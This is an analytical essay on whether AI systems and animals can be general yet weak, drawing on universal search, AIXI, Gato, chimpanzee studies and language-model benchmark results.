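Even if a general learner were weak only temporarily, it would show that a system can be both general and weak. But a general learner might also never become strong, for several reasons.

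One reason a machine that can learn new domains might still perform poorly is that it learns too slowly. If it learns a thousand times more slowly than a person, it needs 20,000 years to learn what a person learns in 20. A universal method can also be too slow to be useful.

A learner can also run out of examples. Suppose it needs to see a hundred floods to predict which fields will be under water, and the river floods once every ten years. It will need a thousand years of observations, however fast its processor is. As Bennett points out, systems that need many examples cope badly with anything unusual, because unusual things by definition provide few examples.

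Limited memory can stop a system from improving even if it never stops learning. Suppose a system gains two points a week from practice but forgets a tenth of its points each week. Its score levels off at 20 points, where it forgets as much as it gains. Real systems also have to forget. NARS, for example, has a forgetting mechanism because its storage and processing time are limited.

Finally, a learner may have no reason to practise. Most adults could learn Finnish, but few do. Chollet's formula leaves out motivation because he assumes that a system aims to become skilled and doesn't try to explain why.

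The critic could reply that a machine, unlike a person, might get more memory or redesign itself. But designing better AI is very hard, and a weak generalist is bad at hard tasks, so its owners are more likely to upgrade it than it is to redesign itself. Such an upgrade would turn a weak generalist into a strong one, which presupposes that weak generalists can exist. How long one stays weak will depend on what its owners want and can afford.

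### General intelligence as all or nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, whereas Chollet holds that generality comes in degrees. Ruthenis mainly compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. For a system that only just lacks this ability, some computations are impossible no matter how much time it has. According to Ruthenis, humans are similarly universal because they can understand anything mathematics can describe, though they may need pen and paper when their working memory runs out.

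Ruthenis explicitly allows for weak generalists, so two minds could be equally general in his sense but perform very differently. The part of a mind that makes it general might have little computing power, or be active only some of the time, as in people, who don't always concentrate. Instincts might override it, or the mind might be bad at directing it. Humans, for example, had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

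Ruthenis doubts that AI would stay at this stage for long. He expects developers to use far more computing power than general intelligence requires, so a system might go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of training. This prediction would change if developers used less computing power. Ruthenis also considers stopping the training as soon as general intelligence appears and studying the resulting weak AGI, but he thinks this would require much better tools for seeing what happens inside an AI system.

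Ruthenis thinks developers would need these tools because behaviour alone can't distinguish a weak AGI from a capable system that isn't general. Specialised routines would still control nearly everything a weak AGI did. He gives the example of a language model that learns from its prompt that a nonsense word stands for −1 and then correctly adds 3 to it. The model may only have put this value into a routine it already had for arithmetic with variables, even though it seems to have learned something new. With enough routines, some of them very abstract, a system could handle almost any question without developing a new way of thinking.

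It is hard to design a test that would settle this. We could train a system only on texts written before a certain date and see whether it makes the discoveries that came later. The system may be able to make the discoveries of the next few months just by combining ideas already in the texts, but if the test covers the next eighty years, nearly every human would fail it too.

Ruthenis's claim is more convincing for a single test than for a long period of learning. Suppose we invent a subject with its own rules and let a system study it for months, keeping a record of everything it learns. A system that only fills in blanks should stop improving when its existing routines are no longer enough, whereas a weak AGI should keep improving, even if slowly. We also judge other people largely by what they do, such as developing science. Ruthenis could reasonably reply that people all have the same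 kind of brain, so one person's discovery is evidence about everyone. But this reply accepts that we first learned about humans from their behaviour.

### When failure counts against a capacity

The physicist David Deutsch has an even stronger view of what makes people general. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can come to understand anything that can be explained. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay in the magazine Aeon, he argues that programmers can't create this ability by specifying or testing a program's outputs, because nobody can write down a new explanation in advance and then check whether a machine produces it. On this view, a universal explainer could do badly on every test we have, even where a program that can't explain anything does well.

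Deutsch is right that a score on familiar tasks can miss the ability to produce new explanations. But if no result could count for or against that ability, we could credit anything with it. Linguists and psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness.

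Most people can't follow the sentence "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" when they hear it. With a pencil and a minute, they can work out that the manager hired a clerk, the clerk lost a letter, and the letter arrived. They already knew enough English to understand the sentence, but they ran out of working memory when they heard it.

Chaz Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*. He argues that when a machine fails at something people can do, it may lack the underlying ability, or something more superficial may have stopped it from showing that ability. He recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which place similar constraints on people and machines. For example, a machine that has to identify a picture with only a fraction of the detail that people see is at a disadvantage that has little to do with recognising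 objects.

The distinction is useful only if we can check whether the supposed obstacle explains the poor performance. As the sentence about the letter suggests, we can remove the obstacle without giving away the answer and see whether performance improves. If a machine is a general learner that can hold only three facts in memory at once, it should be able to learn unfamiliar subjects when each problem involves three facts or fewer, and it should manage longer problems if it can take notes. If it fails at problems with two facts, or if notes make no difference, the memory limit wasn't the explanation. The notes mustn't contain a solution written by someone else, because we would then be testing that person's ability.

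If an excuse of this kind fails, the system may still have the capacity, since a different obstacle may be responsible. But each new excuse needs its own prediction, and each failed prediction makes it less believable that the system has the capacity. If defenders of the claim can always blame some further lack of memory, time, data or motivation, no result could count against it. The same defence would allow them to claim that a rock is a universal explainer that lacks memory and motivation.

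## Universal methods that perform poorly in practice

Computer scientists have long had methods they can prove are general, without inferring it from test scores. Given enough time and memory, such a method solves every problem in some very large class. On a real computer, it can usually solve only the tiny ones.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, they meant it as a universal problem-solving machine. In a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, Newell also described it as a tool for studying how people solve problems.

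GPS uses means–ends analysis. It finds a difference between the current situation and the goal, then looks for an action that would reduce it. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. For example, if you are at home and want to be at a hotel in another city, the main difference is distance. A train would reduce it, but trains leave from the station, so getting to the station becomes the new goal. A bus would help with that, and so on.

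The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* traces how GPS solved the logic problem of turning "(if not P, then Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS rejected one rule because meeting its conditions would have been no easier than solving the original problem. It then used another rule to turn "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", and swapped P and Q.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was the first program to separate knowledge about a problem from the strategy for solving it, according to textbook extracts collected by Taylor & Francis. Users described the possible situations and actions, and which actions reduced which differences from the goal. The same strategy then worked on logic, algebra and river-crossing puzzles. But GPS never solved a real-world problem, according to the same extracts.

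One reason is that the number of possible action sequences grows extremely fast with their length. If there are ten possible actions at every step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps. A computer that checked a million per second would need about three million years to check them all. If means–ends analysis cut the choice to three actions per step, the same computer would need about an hour, but a problem with forty steps would still take it almost 400,000 years. Another reason is that somebody had to describe the problem exactly, which is easy for a puzzle with fixed rules but much harder for a business that is losing money.

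### Weak methods and knowledge

In *Heuristic Programming* (1969), Newell called methods like this "weak". Other examples are generating possible answers and testing each one, and hill climbing, which means repeatedly making the small change that most improves the result. Weak methods work on many problems because they require very little information about any of them. Newell argued that more general methods tend to be less powerful, because a more specialised method can exploit every extra fact about a problem. The no-free-lunch theorems rest on a similar idea.

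For example, if a list of a million names is in random order, finding a particular name takes about half a million looks on average. If the list is alphabetical, we can look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes at most twenty looks, but it doesn't work on an unsorted list.

The trade-off applies to single methods, and a system can have more than one. A person who knows both ways of searching can use the fast one on sorted lists and the slow one on the rest. Newell's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a system with only general methods to be weak, but it doesn't show that every general system must be weak.

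*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Edward Feigenbaum, 1977) concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge of the subject, and much less from how it reasons. Feigenbaum had worked on DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules from measurements of their fragments. Its knowledge of chemistry allowed it to rule out most candidate structures without examining them, but relying on that knowledge limited its range, since rules about molecules don't help with unrelated subjects.

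Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, seems to disagree with Feigenbaum. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems built on hand-written knowledge. Bennett replies that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". But Feigenbaum and Sutton may both be largely right. A program that learns from data also acquires knowledge, so its power can come from knowledge that nobody wrote in.

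### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin, whose measure of difficulty Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used for letter series, also devised universal search, a much more general method than GPS. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, introduces it with two programs that might solve the same problem. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed and stop when one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program alone. Universal search does the same with every possible program.

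There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get an equal share of the time. An l-bit program gets a share of 2^(−l), which is 1/8 for a 3-bit program and 1/1,024 for a 10-bit one. Most programs either never finish or print nonsense, so the search has to check every answer. It therefore suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as making a school timetable with no clashes.

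If a program of length l solves the problem in time t, including the check, it has 1/2^l of the computer and needs 2^l times as long. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives this as the upper limit for the whole search:

Search time ≤ 2^l × t

The search requires knowing only that a good program exists. If the shortest one is 40 bits long, about as much information as five typed characters, and runs for one second, the search could take 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years.

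| Length of a program that runs for 1 second | Longest search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 50 bits | 36 million years |

Faster computers barely help, because doubling the speed makes up for only one extra bit.

Universal search is nevertheless a generalist, though a weak one, in the sense that its performance is almost perfectly even across problems, and anyone could program it. Levin's measure of difficulty is the logarithm of 2^l × t, so in a fixed amount of time the search solves roughly every checkable problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. A computer that carries out a billion steps per second would reach a difficulty of about 46 in a day and 55 in a year.

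It can't learn, though. If we gave it the 40-bit problem again, it would take another 35,000 years. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop a remedy that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s. Experience can provide shorter descriptions of useful programs, for instance by letting new solutions reuse parts of old ones. If it shortened the 40-bit program to 20 bits, the search would take 12 days. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data share with the solution. This fits Feigenbaum's view, because 20 bits of relevant knowledge make the search about a million times faster.

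Hutter also found a way to avoid the factor of 2^l. His algorithm takes at most five times as long as any program that provably solves the problem within a known time limit, plus a delay for finding that program and its proof. Unlike the extra time from Levin's factor, this delay doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is enormous. By his formula, even a 100-bit proof could add more than 10^32 steps, which would take over three million billion years at a billion steps per second.

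### AIXI

Universal search needs someone to give it a problem and a way of checking the answer. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of an agent that starts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give this formula, with slightly simplified notation here:

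aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₜ | The action that AIXI takes at step t |
| q and ℓ(q) | A program that might be running the environment, and its length in bits |
| Last Σ | The total weight of the programs that fit both the past and one imagined future |
| rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ | The reward in that future, up to m steps ahead |
| Each earlier Σ | A sum over everything AIXI might observe after an action |
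| max | The choice of the best action at each later step |
| arg max | The choice of the action to take now |

Suppose AIXI can press a red or a blue button, looks only one step ahead, and has just two programs that fit its past. In the 3-bit program, red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives nothing. In the 5-bit program, blue gives a reward of 3 and red gives nothing. AIXI weights the programs by 1/8 and 1/32, so red is worth 1 × 1/8 = 0.125, blue is worth 3 × 1/32, or about 0.094, and AIXI presses red. If blue gave a reward of 5, it would press blue.

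No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. If we kept running more programs for longer, our estimates of the weights would approach the right values, but we would never know how close they were. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) calls such quantities "limit-computable". Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computing time is again about 2^l × t, so with limits of 40 bits and one second, it would take 35,000 years to choose each action.

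Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation. It samples some possible futures instead of considering all of them, and it replaces the set of all programs with simple models that predict what comes next from the last few dozen bits. They tested it in nine small environments without telling it the rules, and it came close to the best possible score in eight. This is how much practice and thinking time it needed in some of them:

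| Environment | Steps of practice | Thinking time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right cell in a row of four | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Choosing a door without a tiger behind it | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth environment was a version of Pac-Man in which the program could see only what was near it or in its line of sight. It learned to find food, avoid walls and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

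This system is a weak generalist in the learning sense, though over a modest range of tasks. The same learning method coped with mazes, card games and noughts and crosses, but it needed half a million moves to master a game that a child can learn in an afternoon. Veness and colleagues also set its memory length and how far ahead it looked separately for each environment, and they say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the approach by making it easier to add background knowledge, as Feigenbaum would have recommended.

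### Doing badly with unlimited computing power

The approximation is weak because computers are limited, but AIXI itself can do badly even with unlimited computing power, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The reference computer determines which programs are short, and therefore AIXI's prior, which is the probability it assigns to each environment before observing anything.

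Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" for any fixed way of behaving that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing. The prior assigns a high probability to an environment that seems normal as long as AIXI behaves that way, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. As long as AIXI expects more than a tiny reward from continuing, it never tries anything else, so it never finds out whether doing so would really end its rewards.

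Suppose AIXI must predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the fixed behaviour gets one prediction in three right. With the dogmatic prior, AIXI will keep getting a third right, although tossing a coin would get half right. Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", which makes every action look equally good to an AIXI with a limited lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops the version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting at all.

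These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the reference computers behind them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Making the agent explore more would help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to how likely it seems, then acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But some threats are real, and Leike and Hutter warn that thorough exploration can mean taking actions the agent has good reason to expect will be very harmful.

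No universal agent can avoid this problem completely. An agent might face two buttons, one of which leads to a lifetime of reward and the other to none, with no clue which is which. Whichever button it presses first, there is an equally simple environment where that choice is wrong. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that neither AIXI nor any other universal model can in general approach the performance of an agent that knew its environment from the start.

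The dogmatic AIXI does badly because it starts with bad assumptions and never tests them. Its range isn't too narrow, since it gives some weight to every environment that a computer could run. It can also learn; Leike and Hutter point out that it comes to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly.

### Procedures and minds

A critic could say that these are general procedures rather than general intelligences, and that people supply most of the intelligence. This is fair for GPS, whose users had to specify the problem, and for universal search, which needs someone to write the test for a correct solution. It is less convincing for the AIXI approximation, which learned on its own how each environment behaved, although people chose the rewards and settings.

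Slowness alone is not a good reason to deny that a system is general. A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out any program by hand. At one step per second, they would need about 32 years to do what a chip running a billion steps per second does in one second, but this way of computing is still universal.

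A human mind running a thousand times slower than normal would take half an hour to think of a reply that takes us two seconds, and two weeks to finish a crossword that takes us twenty minutes. It couldn't drive, hold a conversation or catch a ball, and a three-year degree would take it 3,000 years. It would be a weak generalist if tests had human time limits, but it would do as well as anyone if it had unlimited time and the questions didn't change while it was thinking.

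The slowed mind takes a thousand times as long over everything, so speeding it up a thousand times would produce an ordinary person without any teaching. The same speed-up would help universal search much less, because the time it needs doubles with every extra bit. The 40-bit problem would take 35 years instead of 35,000, but a 50-bit problem would still take about 36,000. A person doing a crossword avoids trying every combination of letters by using words they already know.

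### Whether speed is part of intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is essential to intelligence. In his view, a creature that can't work out what matters in a changing environment quickly enough to look after itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. The slowed mind would fail this test because it couldn't react to traffic in time to cross a road safely.

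Others think speed affects only how useful an intelligence is. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though they don't consider it unimportant. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, note that psychologists distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential, and usually count intelligence tests as tests of potential. The reasoning is that less able people couldn't solve many difficult problems even with unlimited time.

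Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that intelligence is independent of time. If time didn't matter, exhaustive search would count as intelligent, and building an intelligent machine would look much easier than it is. Achille and Soatto similarly argue that a system with unlimited time and a way of checking answers never needs to learn, so they propose measuring intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or computation.

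If we scored agents by their total reward in an hour, a very fast program that was only slightly better than random could beat a slow, careful one by acting millions of times. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore average the reward over actions. They also design a test that starts with tiny time slots, perhaps a microsecond, and lengthens them until the agent can respond. If the slots doubled in length, they would reach about a second after twenty doublings and about a thousand seconds after thirty. The test could then give the slowed mind problems at a pace that suits it.

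Dennett's standard also depends heavily on the surroundings. Automated traders can react to prices in microseconds, so a person competing with them is far slower relative to them than the slowed mind is relative to us. Yet we wouldn't conclude that people lose their intelligence when they enter a stock exchange. Dennett could reply that people don't have to survive there by trading at that speed, but then his claim is partly about how well a mind fits its environment.

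It seems better to distinguish slow hardware from a slow method. Slow hardware makes a mind less useful without changing which ideas it can reach or how many steps it needs to reach them. A method whose running time doubles with every bit of difficulty lacks some idea of where to look, which we normally count as part of intelligence. The distinction becomes harder to maintain in extreme cases. A mind slowed a trillion times would take 32,000 years to complete a one-second thought, and most of what it was thinking about would be gone before it finished.

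### Performance without intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that is the reverse of a slow but intelligent mind. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in it. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. A judge couldn't tell it from a person, but Block argues that it has no intelligence of its own because its programmers did all the thinking.

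Block's machine would need little computation, but nobody could build it because it would need too much storage. If every word left only ten sensible choices for the next, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Universal search, by contrast, needs little stored knowledge but takes far too long to run.

Leike and Hutter describe a mathematical agent similar to this machine. It stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and repeats a single action forever after. If later rewards count for less and k is large enough, it scores almost the same as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn.

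Block's machine, like Torres Montoya's system with stored solutions, can do only what its makers prepared it for. It runs out of replies after an hour and gains no new abilities from the conversation.

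## Weak but broad systems among animals and machines

Chimpanzees may be the best real example of a mind that can do many kinds of things, but most of them worse than a human adult. A team led by the psychologist Esther Herrmann gave sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 human toddlers. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering locations, comparing quantities and using tools, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence* that the chimpanzees did as well as the toddlers on the physical tasks but worse on the social ones.

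The chimpanzees pass the tests of space, quantities and causes if the standard is a toddler's performance, but they would fail nearly everything if it were an adult's. They are therefore broad only by a low standard, as we would expect of a weak generalist.

Chimpanzees also learn some of their abilities. In groups that use tools, they come to see a stick as a possible tool. Genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from groups without tools don't, so instinct alone can't explain the difference. A digging wasp is much less flexible. It measures its hole before leaving a larva and some prey there, and if interrupted, it has to start again. Birds that store food are closer to strong specialists, because their excellent memory for places usually doesn't help them with other problems.

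Whether apes are general in the learning sense depends on how wide a range we require. Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, counts many beings as general intelligences because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Apes meet that standard, but they wouldn't meet one that required learning algebra, which no chimpanzee has done. Orangutans scored fairly high for evenness in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' analysis, but the difficulty scale depended on how other animals had performed.

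Low scores can also understate what an animal can do. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that a dog would probably score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read.

### General factors in animals

Psychologists have also looked for a general factor in animals like the one in human test scores. Mice are typically tested on learning to fear a signal, avoiding something unpleasant, finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and navigating in water. In most of the rodent studies that Burkart and colleagues reviewed, mice that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 30% to 40% of the variation, compared with about 40% in humans. Mice that scored higher on this factor were also better at working out the meaning of a new item by ruling out the familiar ones.

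Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, are more sceptical. They collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185, so one score typically predicts about 3% of the variation in another.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose there are five tasks, and every pair has a correlation of r. The main factor then explains this share of the variation:

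(1 + 4r) ÷ 5

When r is 0.185, the factor explains about 35% of the variation, which is in the middle of the range for rodents. Even if the tasks had nothing in common, the formula would give 20%, and chance would raise that figure in a small sample. A factor can therefore explain a third of the variation even when individual tasks are only weakly correlated.

The evidence for chimpanzees is mixed. Herrmann's team analysed how individual scores varied and found no single general factor in the chimpanzees or the human children. Since researchers have found a general factor in people many times, the analysis may have missed one in both groups. Burkart and colleagues also point out that human intelligence tests rarely include social tasks. Another study, of 99 chimpanzees on thirteen similar tasks, did find a general factor, and the results were stable when 86 of the animals repeated the tests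 two years later. Most birds that researchers have tested also show a general factor, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, but song sparrows are an exception.

A general factor within a species describes how its members differ, not how versatile they are, so comparisons between species are more relevant here. One analysis combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates and found that some groups did better across the experiments, with great apes doing best. Another compared how often researchers had reported behaviour such as innovation, tool use and deception in 62 species, and found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation. If these differences reflect a general ability, the lowest-ranked species do worse at everything, so they may be weak generalists.

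But separate abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose a lemur has ability A, a monkey has A and B, and an ape has A, B and C. The ape does best overall and the lemur worst, although none has a general ability. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely because it wouldn't explain why higher-scoring species tend to have larger brains. That reply isn't decisive, since an animal with more separate abilities may also need a larger brain.

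*A Modular Mind?*, however, pooled data from 99 individual animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks and found no support for a general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species with similar overall ability may differ mainly in their specialised skills. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, are keener than gorillas on extracting food from things, which could help them with only some tasks.

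### Gato

DeepMind's Gato is the clearest historical candidate for a weak but broad system among machines. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes it as a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It turned words, images, button presses and joint movements into sequences of numbers, and learned to predict the next word or action. It learned games and robotics by imitating recordings of specialist programs.

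Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks. They scored its performance on a scale where 0% matched acting at random and 100% matched the specialist for that task. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, or about three-quarters of them, so guessing doesn't explain its breadth.

Gato was weak compared with specialist systems, but not always compared with people. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, and more than doubled it on 11 of them. It was far worse than a typical adult at conversation, giving replies that were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

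Generality seems to have reduced Gato's performance. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size solely on 51 Atari games, it beat the average human on 44 of them. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system with finite resources does better if it specialises. But Reed and colleagues deliberately kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time. When they compared three sizes of the network, the larger ones did better on average across the tasks, so a bigger generalist might match a smaller specialist.

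Gato's performance was uneven, and its failures weren't confined to the hardest tasks. In BabyAI, a simulated world where the player follows written instructions, it scored above 80% on nearly every level. It scored 75% on the hardest level but only 59% on an easier one that involved unlocking a door.

To test whether Gato could learn something new, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of its training. Its memory for recent events was too short for it to learn these tasks from examples alone, so they gave a smaller version of the network extra training on each. Its earlier training helped it learn to swing a pole upright on a cart and to assemble an object with a robot arm. In a task about collecting apples, earlier training on other tasks added nothing beyond the benefit of training on similar ones. In a boxing game, a network with no earlier training did better than Gato.

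The full-sized Gato did better at a new task with real blocks. In its original training, the robot had always put a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of putting the blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A system trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato could therefore learn to some extent, but mainly tasks similar to those in its original training.

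A later agent was broad but not weak at everything, and its average score doesn't show how much its performance varied between tasks. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) gives that score as 65.8% of the experts' level, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. On 57 Atari games, the agent reached 14.1% of the expert score and 37.6% of the human score, but it beat the average human in 21 of them. It matched the experts on many robot-arm tasks but never learned the one that involved basketball.

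### Accepting every question

Chatbots have an even wider range of inputs than Gato, because people can type anything into them. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested it on 25 language tasks, such as recognising emotions, spotting offensive comments and answering questions. In *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*, they report that it performed about 25% worse on average than the best available systems. The gap tended to be larger on harder tasks.

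A sceptic could say that this sort of range comes only from the input format, since a program that guesses at random also accepts questions on any subject.

A small language model provides a more recent test. The Chinese company Alibaba published scores for a family of models in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is about half as many as Gato. The largest has 235 billion. These are some of their scores before Alibaba trained them to act as assistants, with the multiple-choice results corrected for guessing in brackets:

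| Test | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 53% (37%) | 88% (84%) |
| Graduate-level science questions | 27% (2%) | 47% (30%) |
| School maths in English | 60% | 94% |
| School maths in several languages | 31% | 84% |
| Competition maths | 32% | 72% |
| Writing short programs | 37% | 81% |

The sceptic is right about the small model on graduate-level science, where it answers the questions but does no better than expected from guessing. On school maths, it has to produce a number instead of choosing from a list, so a score of 60% requires some skill. The same model can therefore have real ability in one subject and merely process the questions in another, without skill at answering them.

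The small model is also less clearly weak than it looks in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the test of 57 subjects, found that online workers without special expertise got 34.5% of the questions right. The small model scores higher, although a competent adult should beat it at school maths. Its training text covered law, medicine and astronomy, which most people know little about, so it isn't weak in every subject by the standard of a typical adult.

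The small model's performance is also uneven across languages. The multilingual maths problems are translations from the same collection as the English ones, so they require the same calculations. But the small model's score falls from 60% in English to 31% on the translated problems, while the large model's falls only from 94% to 84%. Much of the small model's failure seems to be due to language rather than the difficulty of the maths.

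Combining tasks is another way to separate real breadth from a general format. Burden gives the example of solving an equation in the form of a Latin poem. Someone could write one program for equations and another for poems, but there are too many combinations to write a program for each. If a weak system can handle simple combinations that its makers didn't anticipate, such as adding two numbers and giving the answer in a rhyme, it has more than a set of separate skills. The sceptic has a stronger case if the system can add and rhyme but never do both together.

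### Do breadth and strength rise together?

The larger Qwen3 model does better on every test in the table, and studies of many models show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor: models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Larger models usually scored higher on this factor, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor may reflect achievement (what the models have learned) rather than general intelligence.

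Other analyses support the view that models' abilities are less unified. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one. These were reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling (the ability to predict text). The research group Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large common factor and a smaller one that it named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that scored high on the smaller factor were relatively good at tasks with many steps but relatively bad at tasks involving pictures.

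These correlations depend partly on which models are in the sample. Burkart and colleagues warn that a general factor looks stronger when the animals differ more in overall ability, and the same applies to AI. If a sample includes both tiny and enormous models, the enormous ones will score higher on nearly every test, and the scores will correlate strongly. Among models of similar overall ability, particular skills account for more of the differences in scores.

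Dhar and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They compared leading language models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that was better at the puzzles wasn't necessarily more popular. Models' rankings also didn't carry over reliably to practical tasks such as answering programming questions. This doesn't contradict Ilić and Gignac, because the comparison was among leading models. Similarly, the world's best sprinters may not be the best jumpers, even though nearly all of them can jump farther than most people.

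As with Spearman's *g*, strong correlations between test scores leave room for weak generalists. It is strong specialists that should be rare.

Breadth and strength rise together when the passing score is fixed, but that is partly because a model with higher scores tends to pass more tests. With scores corrected for guessing, the smallest Qwen3 model passes one of the six tests when the passing score is 50%, and the largest passes five. When the passing score is 25%, the smallest passes five and the largest passes all six. The correlation between breadth and strength is therefore no reason to think that a system has to be strong before it can be broad.

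Correlations among existing models also reflect how people build them. Companies usually train large and small models on similar mixtures of text, so the models learn about many of the same subjects. If companies trained most models for single jobs, the correlations would probably be weaker.

### Strong models that fail at easy things

If language models were perfectly even, they would fail only on questions above a certain difficulty, and making them stronger would only raise that level. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). They gave several families of models questions in five areas, including addition, anagrams, geography and science, and compared the results with how difficult people found the questions.

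The models tended to do worse on questions that people found hard. But even the stronger models, which solved many difficult problems, made some mistakes on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty below which users could safely trust the answers. The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question, so they more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible.

Suppose one model gets everything right up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond it, while another gets 95% right at every level up to 8. The second is far more capable, but on 200 questions of difficulty 1, the first will make no mistakes and the second about ten. A weak system that is general in the sense of performing evenly can therefore be more reliable at simple work than a much stronger one.

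A model can improve in every subject and still get some easy questions wrong in each. Ilić and Gignac found correlations between average scores on whole tests, which don't reveal such mistakes.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer one explanation for such mistakes. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make an image recognition program misidentify the object shown. Some critics concluded that these programs had never learned what the objects were, but later experiments showed that the programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with optical illusions, which fool people without making anyone doubt that people are intelligent.

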